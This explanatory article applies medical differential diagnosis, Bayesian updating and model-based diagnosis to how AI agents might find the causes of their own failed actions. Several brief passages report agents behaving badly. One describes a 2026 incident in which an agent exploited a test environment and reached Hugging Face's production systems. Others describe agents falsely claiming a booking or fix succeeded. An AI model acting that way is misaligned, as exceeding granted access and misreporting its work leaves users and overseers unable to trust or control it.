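# Teaching AI agents to consider several causes when their own actions fail

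## What is a differential diagnosis of an agent's own failure?

In medicine, a differential diagnosis is a list of conditions that could each explain a patient's problem. The clinician ranks them and revises the list as evidence comes in. An AI agent can keep a similar list of possible causes when one of its actions fails. Without one, it may accept the first explanation that fits and stop considering others before the evidence warrants it, a common error in medicine known as premature closure.

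An agent here is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools (a file editor, a command line, a search engine) and reading the results. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, explains in its glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) that the model on its own only takes in text and produces text. The program around the model, called the scaffold, sets its prompts, tools, memory and order of steps. Some engineers reserve "harness" for the part that runs the loop of tool calls and results, but the AI developer Anthropic uses the two words as synonyms in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. A trajectory is the full record of a run, with the agent's reasoning, actions and observations.

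An agent's failure can appear as an error message from a command, as a check that rejects the command's result, or only later, when someone finds a bad outcome. In Anthropic's example of the last kind, a booking agent ends its run by announcing that it has booked the flight, but the booking succeeded only if the airline's database holds a reservation. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists "hallucinated completion" and "partial completion" among the failures that companies have met in deployed agents. These are hard for an agent to diagnose because it gets no signal during the run that anything is wrong.

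### How a clinician builds the list

The National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) describes diagnosis as a loop. The clinician gathers information from the patient's history, an examination, tests and colleagues, interprets it, and forms a working diagnosis, which may be a single condition or a list. New information shortens the list. Once one or two candidates remain, the clinician checks whether the leading diagnosis explains the signs and symptoms, whether it fits what else is known about the patient, and whether one diagnosis is enough. If the diagnosis fails these checks, the clinician goes through the loop again. The clinician needs enough confidence to choose between treating now and testing further, not certainty. How much confidence is enough depends on the harm that the treatment, the test and the delay could each do.

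Likelihood alone is a bad way to order the list of possible diagnoses. *A Learning Health Care System Using Computer-Aided Diagnosis* points out that the most probable disease may matter little to the patient's outcome, while missing a rarer, more severe one can be disastrous. Pietarinen and Stanley (2025), in *The logic of medical reasoning*, describe a 54-year-old man with sudden, severe chest pain. His physicians first considered angina and a heart attack. After finding a heart murmur and, on a scan, an enlarged aorta, they diagnosed an aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. The National Academies list dissection among the conditions that doctors should test for or treat even on slight suspicion.

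A list of possible causes can also omit the right one. *Effects of a computerised diagnostic decision support tool on diagnostic quality*, the protocol for a trial in emergency departments, cites earlier research in which misdiagnosis was most common when the physician had never considered the right diagnosis. Those physicians explained away findings that didn't fit. This is a good reason to include a line for causes nobody has thought of yet.

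### The same steps for an agent

Suppose an agent edits a configuration file, which holds the settings a program reads when it starts. It then runs the project's test suite, a set of automatic checks on the software, and the suite fails.

The edit is the obvious candidate because it was the last change and the agent made it, but there are at least two other ordinary explanations. The test environment may be outdated, with an old library version that would have made the suite fail yesterday too. Or one of the tests may be unreliable, passing on some runs and failing on others even when nothing has changed. The fourth entry on the list is "something not yet listed".

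A candidate cause is useful only if it is specific enough to predict what a test would show. "Something is off with the configuration" is too vague to do this. If the agent's edit broke the test suite, the suite should pass with the old file restored and fail again with the edit put back. If the environment is outdated, the suite should fail with either version of the file and pass once the agent builds a fresh environment. If a test is unreliable, repeated runs of the same code should give mixed results. If none of these patterns appears, it becomes more likely that the cause is one the agent hasn't listed, and the agent has to think of more.

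Two complications of medical diagnosis also apply to an agent's failures. First, a failure may occur only when two causes are present together. If the agent's edit uses a setting that only a newer version of a library supports, either undoing the edit or updating the library will make the failure go away. Second, the danger of a possible cause matters as well as its likelihood. If a live service reads the edited file, the agent has reason to check its edit first, even when an unreliable test is the likelier cause, because a bad setting could be doing damage while the agent reruns tests.

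### Where the fault can lie

The three causes named in the example each belong to a general type, and an agent can go through these and other types when it builds its list.

| Family | What can go wrong | What it could be in the example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's reasoning | It overlooks, invents or misreads information | The agent took a harmless warning for a failure |
| Its action | The action doesn't match the plan, or has a mistake in it | The agent edited the wrong copy of the file |
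| The tool | The tool breaks, or returns only part of its output | The editor saved half the file |
| The environment | The surrounding software or data is stale or broken | The library version is too old |
| The instructions | The request is vague, incomplete or mistaken | The user named a setting that no longer exists |
| The check | The test rejects correct work, or gives inconsistent results | The test is unreliable |

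Published schemes classify failures differently, which matters when choosing one to give an agent as a starting list. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) sorts failures into ten types under reasoning, control flow and action, such as overlooking something in the agent's history, repeating earlier steps for no reason, or calling a tool incorrectly. Nearly all ten place the fault in the agent's own conduct, and none covers a faulty check, so an agent working from that list could not classify the unreliable test. It could do so with the scheme in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which assigns the fault to the model, the harness, the environment or the grader (the program that scores the result).

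A family is still too broad to test. *AgentRx* (2026), a method for diagnosing failed runs, narrows its categories with yes-or-no questions. For a misread tool result, the questions include whether the agent had received relevant output by the failing step, whether it drew a conclusion from that output, and whether the conclusion contradicts the output or omits a crucial part of it.

Faults outside the agent's reasoning are common enough that a differential diagnosis should include them. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) examined 385 faults from 40 open-source agent projects. Mismatched data formats accounted for 28.0% of root causes, and "dependency drift", in which the outside libraries that a program relies on change, accounted for 21.9%. These percentages shouldn't be read as the odds for a particular failure, because they describe bugs that developers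 reported in agent software rather than mistakes that agents made while running.

MAST, a taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems, offers evidence on instructions as a cause of failure. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), it organises 1,642 recorded runs into 14 failure modes. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* reports a smaller count of about 200 runs, in which specification problems made up the largest share of failures, at 41.77%.

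The check itself deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems from a popular coding benchmark, and 59.4% of them had serious flaws in the tests or the task description. In one, the tests import a function by a name that the description never mentions, so many correct solutions crash with an import error. From inside the run, that looks exactly like the agent's own mistake. (OpenAI chose the 138 because its o3 model kept failing them, so the share for the whole benchmark may well be lower.)

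### Symptoms, causes and root causes

The symptom is what someone observes, such as a failing test suite. The immediate cause is what directly produces the symptom, such as a number in quotation marks where the program expects a bare number. The root cause is the reason the quotation marks are there. The agent may have skimmed the documentation, or the documentation may be wrong.

How far back a diagnosis should go depends partly on how "root cause" is defined. Raj and colleagues define it as the first divergence from a correct run. Bi and colleagues look for the failure whose later effects best explain the bad outcome. They reason that capable agents often repair their early mistakes, so the first mistake may not be the one that mattered. The two definitions can pick out different steps in the same run. Bi and colleagues tested their method on failed runs in which annotators had generally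 marked the first mistake. With one model, many of the method's answers were a later step in the same chain of events. The first divergence is probably more useful for preventing a repeat, but finding the mistake that is still doing harm may be enough to rescue a run in progress.

A symptom can be far removed from its root cause. Raj and colleagues describe a 2026 security incident in which an agent running on OpenAI models exploited weaknesses in a test environment and then got into Hugging Face's production systems. Investigators analysed more than 70,000 messages and files to reconstruct the sequence of events, and each time they went back through the material, they found evidence they had missed before.

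### Repair without explanation

Suppose the agent restores the old file and the test suite passes. This doesn't prove that changing the file caused the failure, because an unreliable test might have passed on that run anyway. The National Academies likewise warn doctors that a patient's improvement after treatment doesn't prove the diagnosis, because the patient may have improved for some other reason.

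People can also fix a problem without knowing which of their changes fixed it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research results. A researcher found overly strict grading (it penalised "96.12" where the expected answer had more decimal places), ambiguous task descriptions, and tasks with random elements that no one could reproduce exactly. After Anthropic fixed the bugs and switched to a less restrictive scaffold, the score was 95%. The two scores alone aren't enough to tell how much of the gain came from the scaffold.

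Professional programmers often deliberately aim only to repair a fault. In *A Grounded Theory of Debugging in Professional Software Engineering Practice*, Li and Coblenz (2026) observed twelve experienced developers on 17 debugging tasks. The developers spent an average of 57% of their time working out what was wrong and 13% writing the fix, yet they tried to learn only as much about the code as they needed to fix it. None of them stated formal hypotheses. One loosely suspected four causes of a fault in a web form, but held off checking any of them to avoid jumping to conclusions, and worked through the system layer by layer until they traced the fault to one operator in the code.

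That is some evidence against demanding a written list for every failure, though twelve people is a small sample. Stopping early can also lead to rework. In 9 of the 17 tasks, the developer tested a fix and then had to go back to working out what was wrong. For an agent, a quick repair seems reasonable when the fix is easy to undo and nobody will draw a lesson from it. It becomes less reasonable if the agent then stores a rule for next time or tells a user why the run failed.

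### When the agent investigates itself

In much of the research on explaining failed runs, a separate model judges the record of a finished run. Raj and colleagues, for example, give their judges read-only access. An agent diagnosing its own failure mid-run has one clear advantage over such a judge, because it can rerun the suite, but it is otherwise in a worse position.

An agent diagnosing its own failure may have caused the problem it is investigating. If it put a number in quotation marks because it misread the documentation, it will find nothing wrong when it rechecks the edit based on the same misreading.

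The agent's actions may also have changed the evidence. A rerun can overwrite the log of the first failure, and a hasty fix can remove the state that would have explained it. Anthropic warns that leftover files, cached data and exhausted resources from one attempt can make later attempts fail together, so an agent that retries five times in the same environment may be causing some of its own failures. Doctors face a similar problem when health problems arise during treatment. Copying the log and the file before rerunning or changing anything takes little effort and preserves the evidence.

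Hugging Face explains that an agent's earlier reasoning stays in the context window during a run, alongside the conversation and the tool results. So if the agent writes at one step that its edit must have broken the test suite, it reads that sentence at the next step together with the test output. Nothing marks the sentence as a guess unless the agent recorded it as one. A colleague new to the problem would have only the test output.

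### What a wrong explanation costs

In the failing suite example, suppose the real cause is an unreliable test but the agent blames its edit. It changes the setting and reruns the suite, which fails, then tries a third value, and the suite fails again. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* mentions a catalogue of 63 incidents with deployed agents that includes runaway loops, endless retries and exhausted budgets. These need not all have started with a wrong diagnosis, since a missing stop condition also produces a loop, but a wrong diagnosis can easily lead to one.

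The test happens to pass with the fourth value. The agent then writes to its long-term memory that this setting works only with that value. The scaffold will insert this lesson into later runs, probably without the failed attempts that might make a reader doubt it. A wrong diagnosis can do more harm in systems that learn from their failed trajectories or modify their own components, which Raj and colleagues describe as a growing practice. If such a system attributes a fault in the grader to the model, it will train the model to fix a problem the model doesn't have.

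Finally the agent tells the user that a bad setting had broken the suite and that it has corrected the setting. Both claims are false. The unreliable test is still there, and the file now holds a value that nobody asked for. If another agent reads the report, the error can spread further because, as *The Ineliminable Anchor* notes, one agent's output becomes another's input. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents, requires its analyses of failed runs to separate confirmed errors from uncertain or inferred causes and to cite a specific file and field for every claim. Under that rule, the agent could have confirmed only that the suite failed three times and passed on the fourth, with a different value in the file each time.

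## How should an agent weigh competing causes and choose the next test?

In the failing test suite example, the agent has four candidate causes: its own edit, an outdated environment, an unreliable test, and something it hasn't listed. The agent can weigh them by giving each a probability and revising it after every diagnostic test. Bayes' rule determines how large each revision should be.

### Bayes' rule for several causes

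For a list of causes $C_1, \dots, C_n$, exactly one of which is the real one, and a test result $r$, the rule is

$$P(C_i \mid r) = \frac{P(C_i)\,P(r \mid C_i)}{\sum_j P(C_j)\,P(r \mid C_j)}$$

The prior $P(C_i)$ is the probability of cause $C_i$ before the test. The likelihood $P(r \mid C_i)$ is the probability of getting result $r$ if $C_i$ is the real cause. The agent multiplies each prior by its likelihood, then divides by the sum of these products so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

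Suppose the agent restores the old file and reruns the suite. If its edit was to blame, the suite should now pass, so a failure has a probability of only 0.05. An outdated environment or an unreliable test would probably make the suite fail anyway. The agent has no idea what an unlisted cause would do, so it puts down 0.5. The suite fails. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Cause | Prior | Probability of failing with the old file | Prior × likelihood | Probability after the failure |
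|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own edit | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.06 |
| Outdated environment | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.180 | 0.43 |
| Unreliable test | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.160 | 0.39 |
| Something else | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.12 |

The edit has gone from the most likely cause to the least likely.

Suppose the agent had left its edit in place and run the suite again. The probability of another failure is 0.95 if the edit is to blame, 0.9 if the environment is outdated, 0.8 if the test is unreliable and 0.9 if the cause is something else. Another failure would raise the probability of "own edit" only from 0.50 to 0.52. Every cause on the list makes that failure likely, so the agent would be wrong to take it as confirmation that the edit is to blame.

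The agent will usually have to guess its priors, but a strong test can make up for a bad guess. An agent that began 80% sure its edit was the cause would be only 20% sure after the failure with the old file. It would have to begin about 94% sure to still think the edit was more likely than not the cause. A weak test can't correct a bad guess because it leaves the agent believing roughly what it believed before.

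The likelihoods are guesses too, and they may be the harder part for a language model. Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026), in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, asked seven models to find hidden faults in simulated gene networks. The models used decisive results well when the researchers told them what each competing cause predicted, but much less well when the models had to work out the predictions themselves.

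### Expected information gain

The agent would like to know how useful a test will be before running it. The usual measure starts from entropy, which expresses uncertainty about the cause as a single number:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is 0 bits when one cause is certain and 2 bits when four causes are equally likely. With the priors above it is 1.76 bits. The expected information gain of a test is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the test, where the average weights each possible result by its probability.

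With the old file restored, the suite fails with probability 0.415, which leaves 1.66 bits of uncertainty about the cause, and passes with probability 0.585, which leaves 0.98 bits. The weighted average is 1.26 bits, so the expected gain from this test is about 0.50 bits. Rerunning the suite with the edit still in place has an expected gain of about 0.02 bits, roughly a twentieth as much.

A test result can be useful even if it barely reduces the agent's uncertainty, as measured by entropy. The failure with the old file lowers the entropy only from 1.76 to 1.66 bits, but the agent has stopped suspecting its edit and will spend its time on the environment and the tests instead.

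There is a second way to compute the same quantity:

$$\text{EIG} = H(\text{result}) - \sum_i P(C_i)\,H(\text{result} \mid C_i)$$

This is the uncertainty about the result now, minus the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew the cause. An unpredictable test therefore isn't necessarily informative. If a check passes or fails at random whatever the cause, its result is very uncertain, but knowing the cause wouldn't reduce that uncertainty, so the difference is zero.

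### Letting a language model choose the question

*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) used this second formula to choose a language model's questions in 20 Questions, a game in which the player identifies, say, an animal or a celebrity from yes-or-no answers. At each turn, the model lists possible answers, and the program discards any that conflict with earlier replies and treats the rest as equally likely. The model then proposes several questions and estimates how probable a "yes" to each would be if each candidate were the answer. The program computes every question's expected information gain, asks the question with the highest, and adds the reply to the history for the next turn.

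In one of their illustrations, the player is trying to identify a man born in the 20th century. The answer to "Does this person prefer thrash metal to death metal?" is very uncertain (0.89 bits), but 0.88 bits of uncertainty would remain even if the player knew who the man was, so the information gain is only 0.01 bits. "Is this person European?" has a gain of 0.80 bits.

In the game, the method identified 93% of the animals with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, compared with 45% when the model made up its own questions. When Choudhury and colleagues replaced the filtered list with the model's raw guesses, the success rate fell to 25%, because the model kept proposing candidates that earlier answers had ruled out and became confident too soon. GPT-4o identified 70% when it was shown the same proposed questions and asked to pick the most informative one.

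A much simpler rule, which kept the filter and asked whichever question split the remaining candidates most evenly, came fairly close to the full method, at 83%. This is encouraging for an agent that can't compute bits, because it may get much of the benefit by ruling out causes that the evidence contradicts and then looking for a test that divides the rest.

I would be wrong to carry these percentages over to debugging, though.

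20 Questions has exactly one right answer, every question takes one turn, and no question can break anything. Treating the remaining candidates as equally likely also ignores knowledge a debugging agent could use, such as that its own last change is a common cause of failure.

### Costs, cheap repairs and stopping

Expected information gain ignores how long a test takes, so a ten-second check and a two-hour rebuild score the same if they are equally informative. In *Troubleshooting under Uncertainty*, Heckerman, Breese and Rommelse (1994) instead aim to get a broken device working at the lowest expected cost. They applied their approach to printers, photocopier feeders, cars and gas turbines.

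Take two possible repairs with costs $C_1$ and $C_2$ and probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ of fixing the device. Trying repair 1 first costs $C_1$ for certain, plus $C_2$ if it doesn't work, which comes to $C_1 + (1-p_1)C_2$. The opposite order costs $C_2 + (1-p_2)C_1$. Repair 1 should therefore go first exactly when

$$\frac{p_1}{C_1} > \frac{p_2}{C_2}$$

A one-minute repair with a 20% chance of working should come before a ten-minute repair with a 60% chance, because it has a higher chance of success per minute. Ordering repairs this way is optimal for any number of them, provided that there is only one fault, the time each repair takes doesn't depend on what came before it, and the troubleshooter makes no other observations between repairs.

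An observation that repairs nothing is worth making only if it lowers the average total time to fix the problem, including the time the observation takes. *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting* (Breese and Heckerman, 1996) gives the example of a computer that can't print over a network. Going straight to repairs takes 13.62 minutes on average. Asking where the printer is first raises the average to 13.71, so it isn't worth doing. Switching the computer to print locally, checking whether anything prints and switching back takes 2 minutes, but it lowers the average total to 12.98 because it separates faults in the computer from faults in the network. Restoring the old configuration file is the same kind of test.

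The methods in both papers plan only one observation ahead. Planning every possible sequence quickly becomes impractical. With 5 components and 3 observations, Heckerman and colleagues count nearly 340,000 endpoints in the decision tree. They also discard old observations that a repair could have made outdated. Likewise, an agent that has just rebuilt its environment should not assume that earlier error messages still apply.

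Under this approach, the agent should stop testing and act once no available test could change its next action enough to justify running the test. If the suite had passed with the old file, "own edit" would stand at 0.81, and the agent could reasonably correct the setting. Another test that raised 0.81 to 0.9 would add little if the agent would make the same correction either way.

Sometimes the agent should ask for help. Heckerman and colleagues include a "service call", which has a fixed cost and always fixes the problem. The troubleshooter should make the call when 1 divided by its cost is greater than $p/C$ for every remaining repair. Suppose that asking the user counts as 20 minutes, and that rebuilding the environment takes 10 minutes and works with probability 0.43. Rebuilding first would take an average of 10 + 0.57 × 20 = 21.4 minutes, because the agent would still have to ask if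 the rebuild failed. That is more than 20 minutes, so the agent should ask straight away, assuming the user can solve the problem.

Other systems stop without calculating whether another test is worthwhile. *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (Marozzo and Liò, 2026) presents an agent that questions people about mechanical, electrical and hydraulic faults. It forms two diagnoses, one by free reasoning and one from an explicit list of causes. If they agree, it still looks for a rival cause it hasn't yet challenged, and it stops when it finds none, has no useful question left, or has asked 20 questions. The agent has no confidence threshold for stopping, which seems sensible because the weights it keeps aren't calibrated probabilities.

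An unlikely cause may also deserve the first test if running other tests could do serious damage when that cause is present. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the configuration points the test suite at a live database, where each run deletes customers' records. Checking the database address takes a minute and yields at most 0.14 bits, less than a third of the gain from restoring the old file and rerunning the suite. But if recovering the records would take 40 hours, running the suite again would add an expected 48 minutes of recovery work, so the agent should check the address before it runs anything.

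### Deriving candidates from contradictions

So far the agent has started with a list of possible causes. Model-based diagnosis, a branch of AI research from the 1980s, derives that list from a description of how the system should behave, so it does not need a catalogue of the ways the system can fail.

De Kleer and Williams (1987), in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, analyze a small circuit in which three multipliers, M1, M2 and M3, feed two adders. Adder A1 adds the outputs of M1 and M2, and adder A2 adds the outputs of M2 and M3. Given the example's inputs, each multiplier should output 6 and each adder 12. A2 does output 12, but A1 outputs 10.

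The prediction of 12 for A1 depended on A1, M1 and M2 all working, so at least one of them is faulty. A set of components that can't all be working is called a conflict. A second conflict is less obvious. If A1 and M1 work, M2 must be outputting 4, so A2 should output 10 if it and M3 also work. A2 outputs 12, so A1, A2, M1 and M3 can't all be working.

A candidate diagnosis has to include at least one member of every conflict. The minimal sets that do so are A1 alone, M1 alone, M2 with A2, and M2 with M3. M2 alone is not enough, because a fault there would have made A2's output wrong too. In *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, Reiter (1987) proved that the diagnoses with no unnecessary faults are always exactly the minimal sets that overlap every conflict.

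De Kleer and Williams then choose the next measurement by expected entropy. If each part has a 1% chance of being faulty, the two most likely explanations are that only A1 is faulty and that only M1 is faulty, each with a probability of 0.478. Measuring M1's output helps distinguish between these two cases. If the output is 6, as it should be, the probability that only A1 is faulty rises to 0.942.

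An agent can reason about its test suite in the same way. It predicted that the suite would pass because it assumed that the edit was right, the environment was up to date and the tests were reliable. The failure shows that at least one of these assumptions is false. If the suite still fails after the agent restores the old file, the assumptions about the environment and the tests can't both be true. A problem with either one could explain both failures, but a bad edit alone can't.

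That doesn't show the edit is correct, because the environment could be outdated and the edit wrong too. In *Characterizing Diagnoses and Systems*, de Kleer, Mackworth and Reiter (1990) point out that a list of minimal diagnoses doesn't in general adequately describe all the possible ones. In a circuit whose parts each fail 1% of the time, ignoring double faults is often harmless. But if an agent's edits are wrong half the time and its environment is independently outdated a fifth of the time, both problems will occur together 10% of the time. The agent can give the combination its own line in the table, or at least fix the environment, restore the edit and rerun the suite.

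A new measurement can also create candidates. Reiter describes a case where M2's output turns out to be 5, which none of the four diagnoses predicted. All four are then wrong, and four new ones replace them, each with three faulty parts. An agent that could only remove causes from its list would have no candidates left.

Language models seem to have difficulty diagnosing two faults at once. In *RoboDx* (2026), a test of diagnosing robot software without seeing its code, Anthropic's Claude Opus named the cause in 32 of 44 cases with one fault, but named both faults in only 10 of 50 cases with two. A procedure that chose tests at random and then calculated the probabilities exactly was right in 47 of the 50 two-fault cases, but in only 22 of the 44 single-fault cases. The prompt didn't tell Opus that there might be two faults, which probably explains part of its lower score on those cases.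 Still, random tests usually provided enough information to identify both faults, so exact inference helped a great deal here.

Model-based diagnosis has demanding requirements. De Kleer and Williams assume that measuring the device doesn't change it, that parts fail independently and that faults don't come and go. A test that fails only some of the time violates the last assumption. The method also needs an accurate description of correct behaviour, which an agent working in a large, unfamiliar codebase seldom has.

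### When the list is wrong or the evidence misleads

Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the causes on the list, however badly they explain the evidence. This is the main reason for including "something else". Suppose that after the failure with the old file, the agent keeps that file, builds a fresh environment and runs the suite ten times. Every run fails. The agent assigns this result a probability of 0.05 if the cause was the edit or the old environment. A test that fails 80% of the time would fail ten times in a row with probability 0.11. The agent again assigns 0.5 for an unlisted cause.

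"Something else" is now the most probable cause at 0.48, followed by the unreliable test at 0.33. Without "something else" on the list, the same calculation would have given the unreliable test 0.63, even though ten straight failures are poor evidence that a test is unreliable.

The probability of "something else" depends heavily on a guess, because nobody knows how likely an unlisted cause is to produce the failures. If the agent had assumed a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.5 for the ten failures, "something else" would have ended at 0.15. The entry doesn't suggest a repair or a test; its use is to prompt the agent to think of more causes or ask for help. Breese and Heckerman similarly treat their "all other" fault as something that only a service call can fix.

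Marozzo and Liò's agent has an "other cause" entry on its list of possible causes, but it isn't allowed to give that entry as its final diagnosis. It can add a specific new cause if it can quote an answer that supports it. Removing this ability lowered the average score of the best cause on the list from 89.2 to 79.3 out of 100, based on closeness to the reported solution. The final diagnosis score fell less, from 79.2 to 76.5, since the agent doesn't always choose the best cause on its list.

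Repeated evidence can also mislead an agent. Suppose it leaves its edit in place and reruns the suite ten times, and the suite fails every time. If the agent treats these as ten independent pieces of evidence, it will raise the probability of "own edit" from 0.50 to 0.70, making the edit more than four times as likely as an outdated environment, up from 2.5 times. But a wrong setting or an old library normally produces the same failure on every run, so the nine reruns after the first barely help the agent distinguish between its edit and the environment, though they do count against an unreliable test. Allowing for this, the agent should put "own edit" at about 0.62, only 2.6 times as likely as the environment.

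An agent can guard against overcounting by limiting how far a single result can move the weights. In Marozzo and Liò's system, one answer can change the odds between two causes by at most a factor of two. But this limit also makes decisive evidence count for much less. In the running example, the failure with the old file should make an outdated environment about seven times as likely as a bad edit. With the limit, the agent would still rate the bad edit as more likely. Updating the weights made little difference to their system's performance, since removing the updates lowered its final score only from 79.2 to 78.5.

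Finally, two causes may produce the same result in every test the agent can run. Gogleva and colleagues could simulate every possible fault and experiment in their 60 networks, but in 7 of them at least one wrong explanation could not be distinguished from the true one. The same can happen when the test suite fails because of an old library version, which might come from the project's list of dependencies or from a cache of earlier downloads. If the agent's only test is a fresh build that replaces both, the suite will pass in either case, and the relative odds of the two causes will not change from their prior value. If one repair fixes both causes, the agent can go ahead with it. Otherwise it needs a different test, such as clearing only the cache.

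## Why do clinicians settle on a wrong diagnosis?

An agent that follows Bayes' rule keeps a candidate cause on its list until the evidence counts against it. Doctors often drop candidates much sooner, and medical researchers have argued for more than twenty years about why. Some blame habits of reasoning that lead doctors to stop looking. Others think the main reason is that doctors don't know which findings separate a disease from others that look like it.

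### Where the idea of cognitive error comes from

For *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*, Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005) collected 100 diagnostic errors from autopsies, hospital quality reviews and voluntary reports. Ninety of the errors involved injury to the patient, including 33 deaths. The researchers read the records and interviewed the doctors where they could to identify what had contributed to each error. Excluding seven cases in which nobody was at fault, they found an average of nearly six contributing factors per case. Organisational problems such as poor communication played a part in 65% of the cases and faulty thinking in 74%, so many cases had both. Premature closure was the most common single cause, while faulty or inadequate knowledge was uncommon.

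Pat Croskerry, an emergency physician in Canada, had already begun to catalogue the biases that might cause such errors. The list has kept growing. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* (Hartigan, Brooks and colleagues, 2020) put the number of biases described in medicine at nearly 40, and *Clarifying the muddle* (Amoretti and Lalumera, 2026) at more than a hundred.

The theory behind the catalogue comes from psychology, where researchers in the 1970s began to distinguish fast, intuitive thinking that relies on recognising patterns (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). Hartigan and colleagues give the example of a patient with diabetes whose left leg is painful, warm and red. A doctor using System 1 may recognise cellulitis, a skin infection, within moments. A doctor who also asks about recent surgery and checks the patient's medicines may also consider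 a blood clot in the leg.

Croskerry, Campbell and Petrie (2023), in *The challenge of cognitive science for medical diagnosis*, describe slow, deliberate thinking (System 2) as less prone to error than fast, intuitive thinking (System 1). Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, argue that errors arise in both, and they reject the idea that doctors would be right more often if they only slowed down. A slow, careful doctor can, for instance, work out the probabilities correctly and dismiss a rare disease that the patient happens to have.

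### Three errors in one case

*From Possible to Probable to Sure to Wrong* (Newman-Toker, 2013) discusses a 44-year-old man who went to hospital after two days of headache and trouble finding words. Scans showed masses in his brain. A biopsy showed signs of vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels, and his doctors made that their provisional diagnosis. They gave him steroids and a drug that suppresses the immune system, and he felt better. Repeated scans over the next few months showed the masses getting worse, but the doctors kept to their diagnosis. Four months after his first visit, he came back disoriented and unable to use or understand language properly. A second biopsy showed glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer.

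The premature closure happened when the doctors stopped asking what else the masses could be. The patient's chart shows the provisional diagnosis gradually becoming a certain one, although no new test had confirmed it.

Anchoring means giving too much weight to the first information or explanation. Here the team gave the first biopsy more weight than every later scan. A doctor can anchor without premature closure. The team would still have been anchoring if they had kept a tumour on the list but continued to rate it as very unlikely after each bad scan.

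Confirmation bias means seeking or favouring evidence that fits an explanation one already holds. Newman-Toker doesn't use the term for this case, but suspects that the team made too much of the patient's improvement. Steroids also relieve the swelling around a brain tumour, so the patient would probably have felt better with either disease. It would be confirmation bias to count the improvement in favour of vasculitis while explaining away the scans, or to order only tests likely to support vasculitis.

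All three leave a doctor attached to the first diagnosis, so a researcher can't tell which one occurred from the final answer alone. Martínez and Martínez (2026), in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, think many experiments with written cases have this problem. An anchor in the original psychological sense can be meaningless, as when someone tells a doctor "you are the 47th patient today", but a patient who suggests a particular disease gives the doctor a hypothesis to confirm. To tell anchoring from confirmation bias, Martínez and Martínez would ask doctors what they suspect before they get the suggestion, and then record which tests they request.

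### The reading-time experiment

In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tried to measure premature closure instead of inferring it from a wrong answer. They reasoned that someone who settles on a diagnosis early should go through the rest of the case faster, while someone still deciding between two should slow down.

They used cases with a salient distracting finding, a striking detail that suggests a wrong diagnosis. In one, a 45-year-old lawyer has pain in his upper abdomen. He has drunk a lot of alcohol, he has spider-shaped blood vessels on his chest, and his liver has an irregular surface. The right diagnosis is cirrhosis, or scarring of the liver. But he also had an operation for prostate cancer five years ago, and a student who seizes on that may answer that the cancer has come back.

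Fifty-eight fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates each diagnosed 12 cases. Four cases had no distracting finding, four had one at the beginning and four had one at the end. The researchers varied which cases came in which version, and no student saw the same case twice. The patient's history, the physical examination and the laboratory results appeared on separate screens, and the software recorded the time spent on each.

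Students had no time limit, but the researchers asked them to imagine a busy emergency room and told them, "Try to work as quickly as possible; the first impression is often correct." They added that speed should not come at the expense of accuracy.

| Distracting finding | Accuracy (0 to 1) | Errors that matched the finding | Seconds per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.490 |
| At the end | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.463 |
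| At the beginning | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.436 |

The distracting finding lowered students' accuracy and led them to give the diagnosis it suggested more than twice as often, whether it came first or last. Its position made no statistically significant difference to either measure, so the gap between 0.17 and 0.11 may be due to chance.

Students spent 11% less time per word on cases with the distracting finding at the beginning than on cases without one. With the finding at the end, the reduction was about 6% and not significant. The physical examination screen probably gives the most informative comparison, since its text was presumably the same in every version. Students read it 16% faster per word when the distracting finding had come at the beginning. In the lawyer's case, that screen included the signs of liver disease.

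Al Essa and colleagues conclude that early biasing information leads to premature closure, but they say that faster reading doesn't prove it, because a student with confirmation bias might also read quickly, looking only for details that fit. They acknowledge that telling students to work fast and trust first impressions may have enlarged the effect, and that experienced doctors may respond differently.

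Mamede, Zandbergen and colleagues (2024), in *Role of knowledge and reasoning processes as predictors of resident physicians' susceptibility*, gave cases with early distracting findings to 68 residents, doctors in specialist training, at two Dutch hospitals. The residents spent more time on the cases with a distracting finding and were less confident in their answers. They seem to have noticed that something was wrong. So I wouldn't assume that a doctor misled by an early detail always stops thinking about the case.

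The students also found the cases very hard. They scored only 0.27 even without a distracting finding. When a case began with one, roughly half of their answers were wrong in ways unrelated to that finding, so many of these errors need an explanation other than bias.

### A distracting finding is also evidence

Norman (2026) replied to the experiment in *The stories the data can tell*, pointing out that the researchers knew which finding was distracting, but the students didn't. To a student, an operation for prostate cancer is one more fact about the patient, and it does make a recurrence more likely. A program that applied Bayes' rule to the case would also shift towards the wrong diagnosis. Norman reports confirming this by using AI to model a Bayesian diagnosis of the cirrhosis case.

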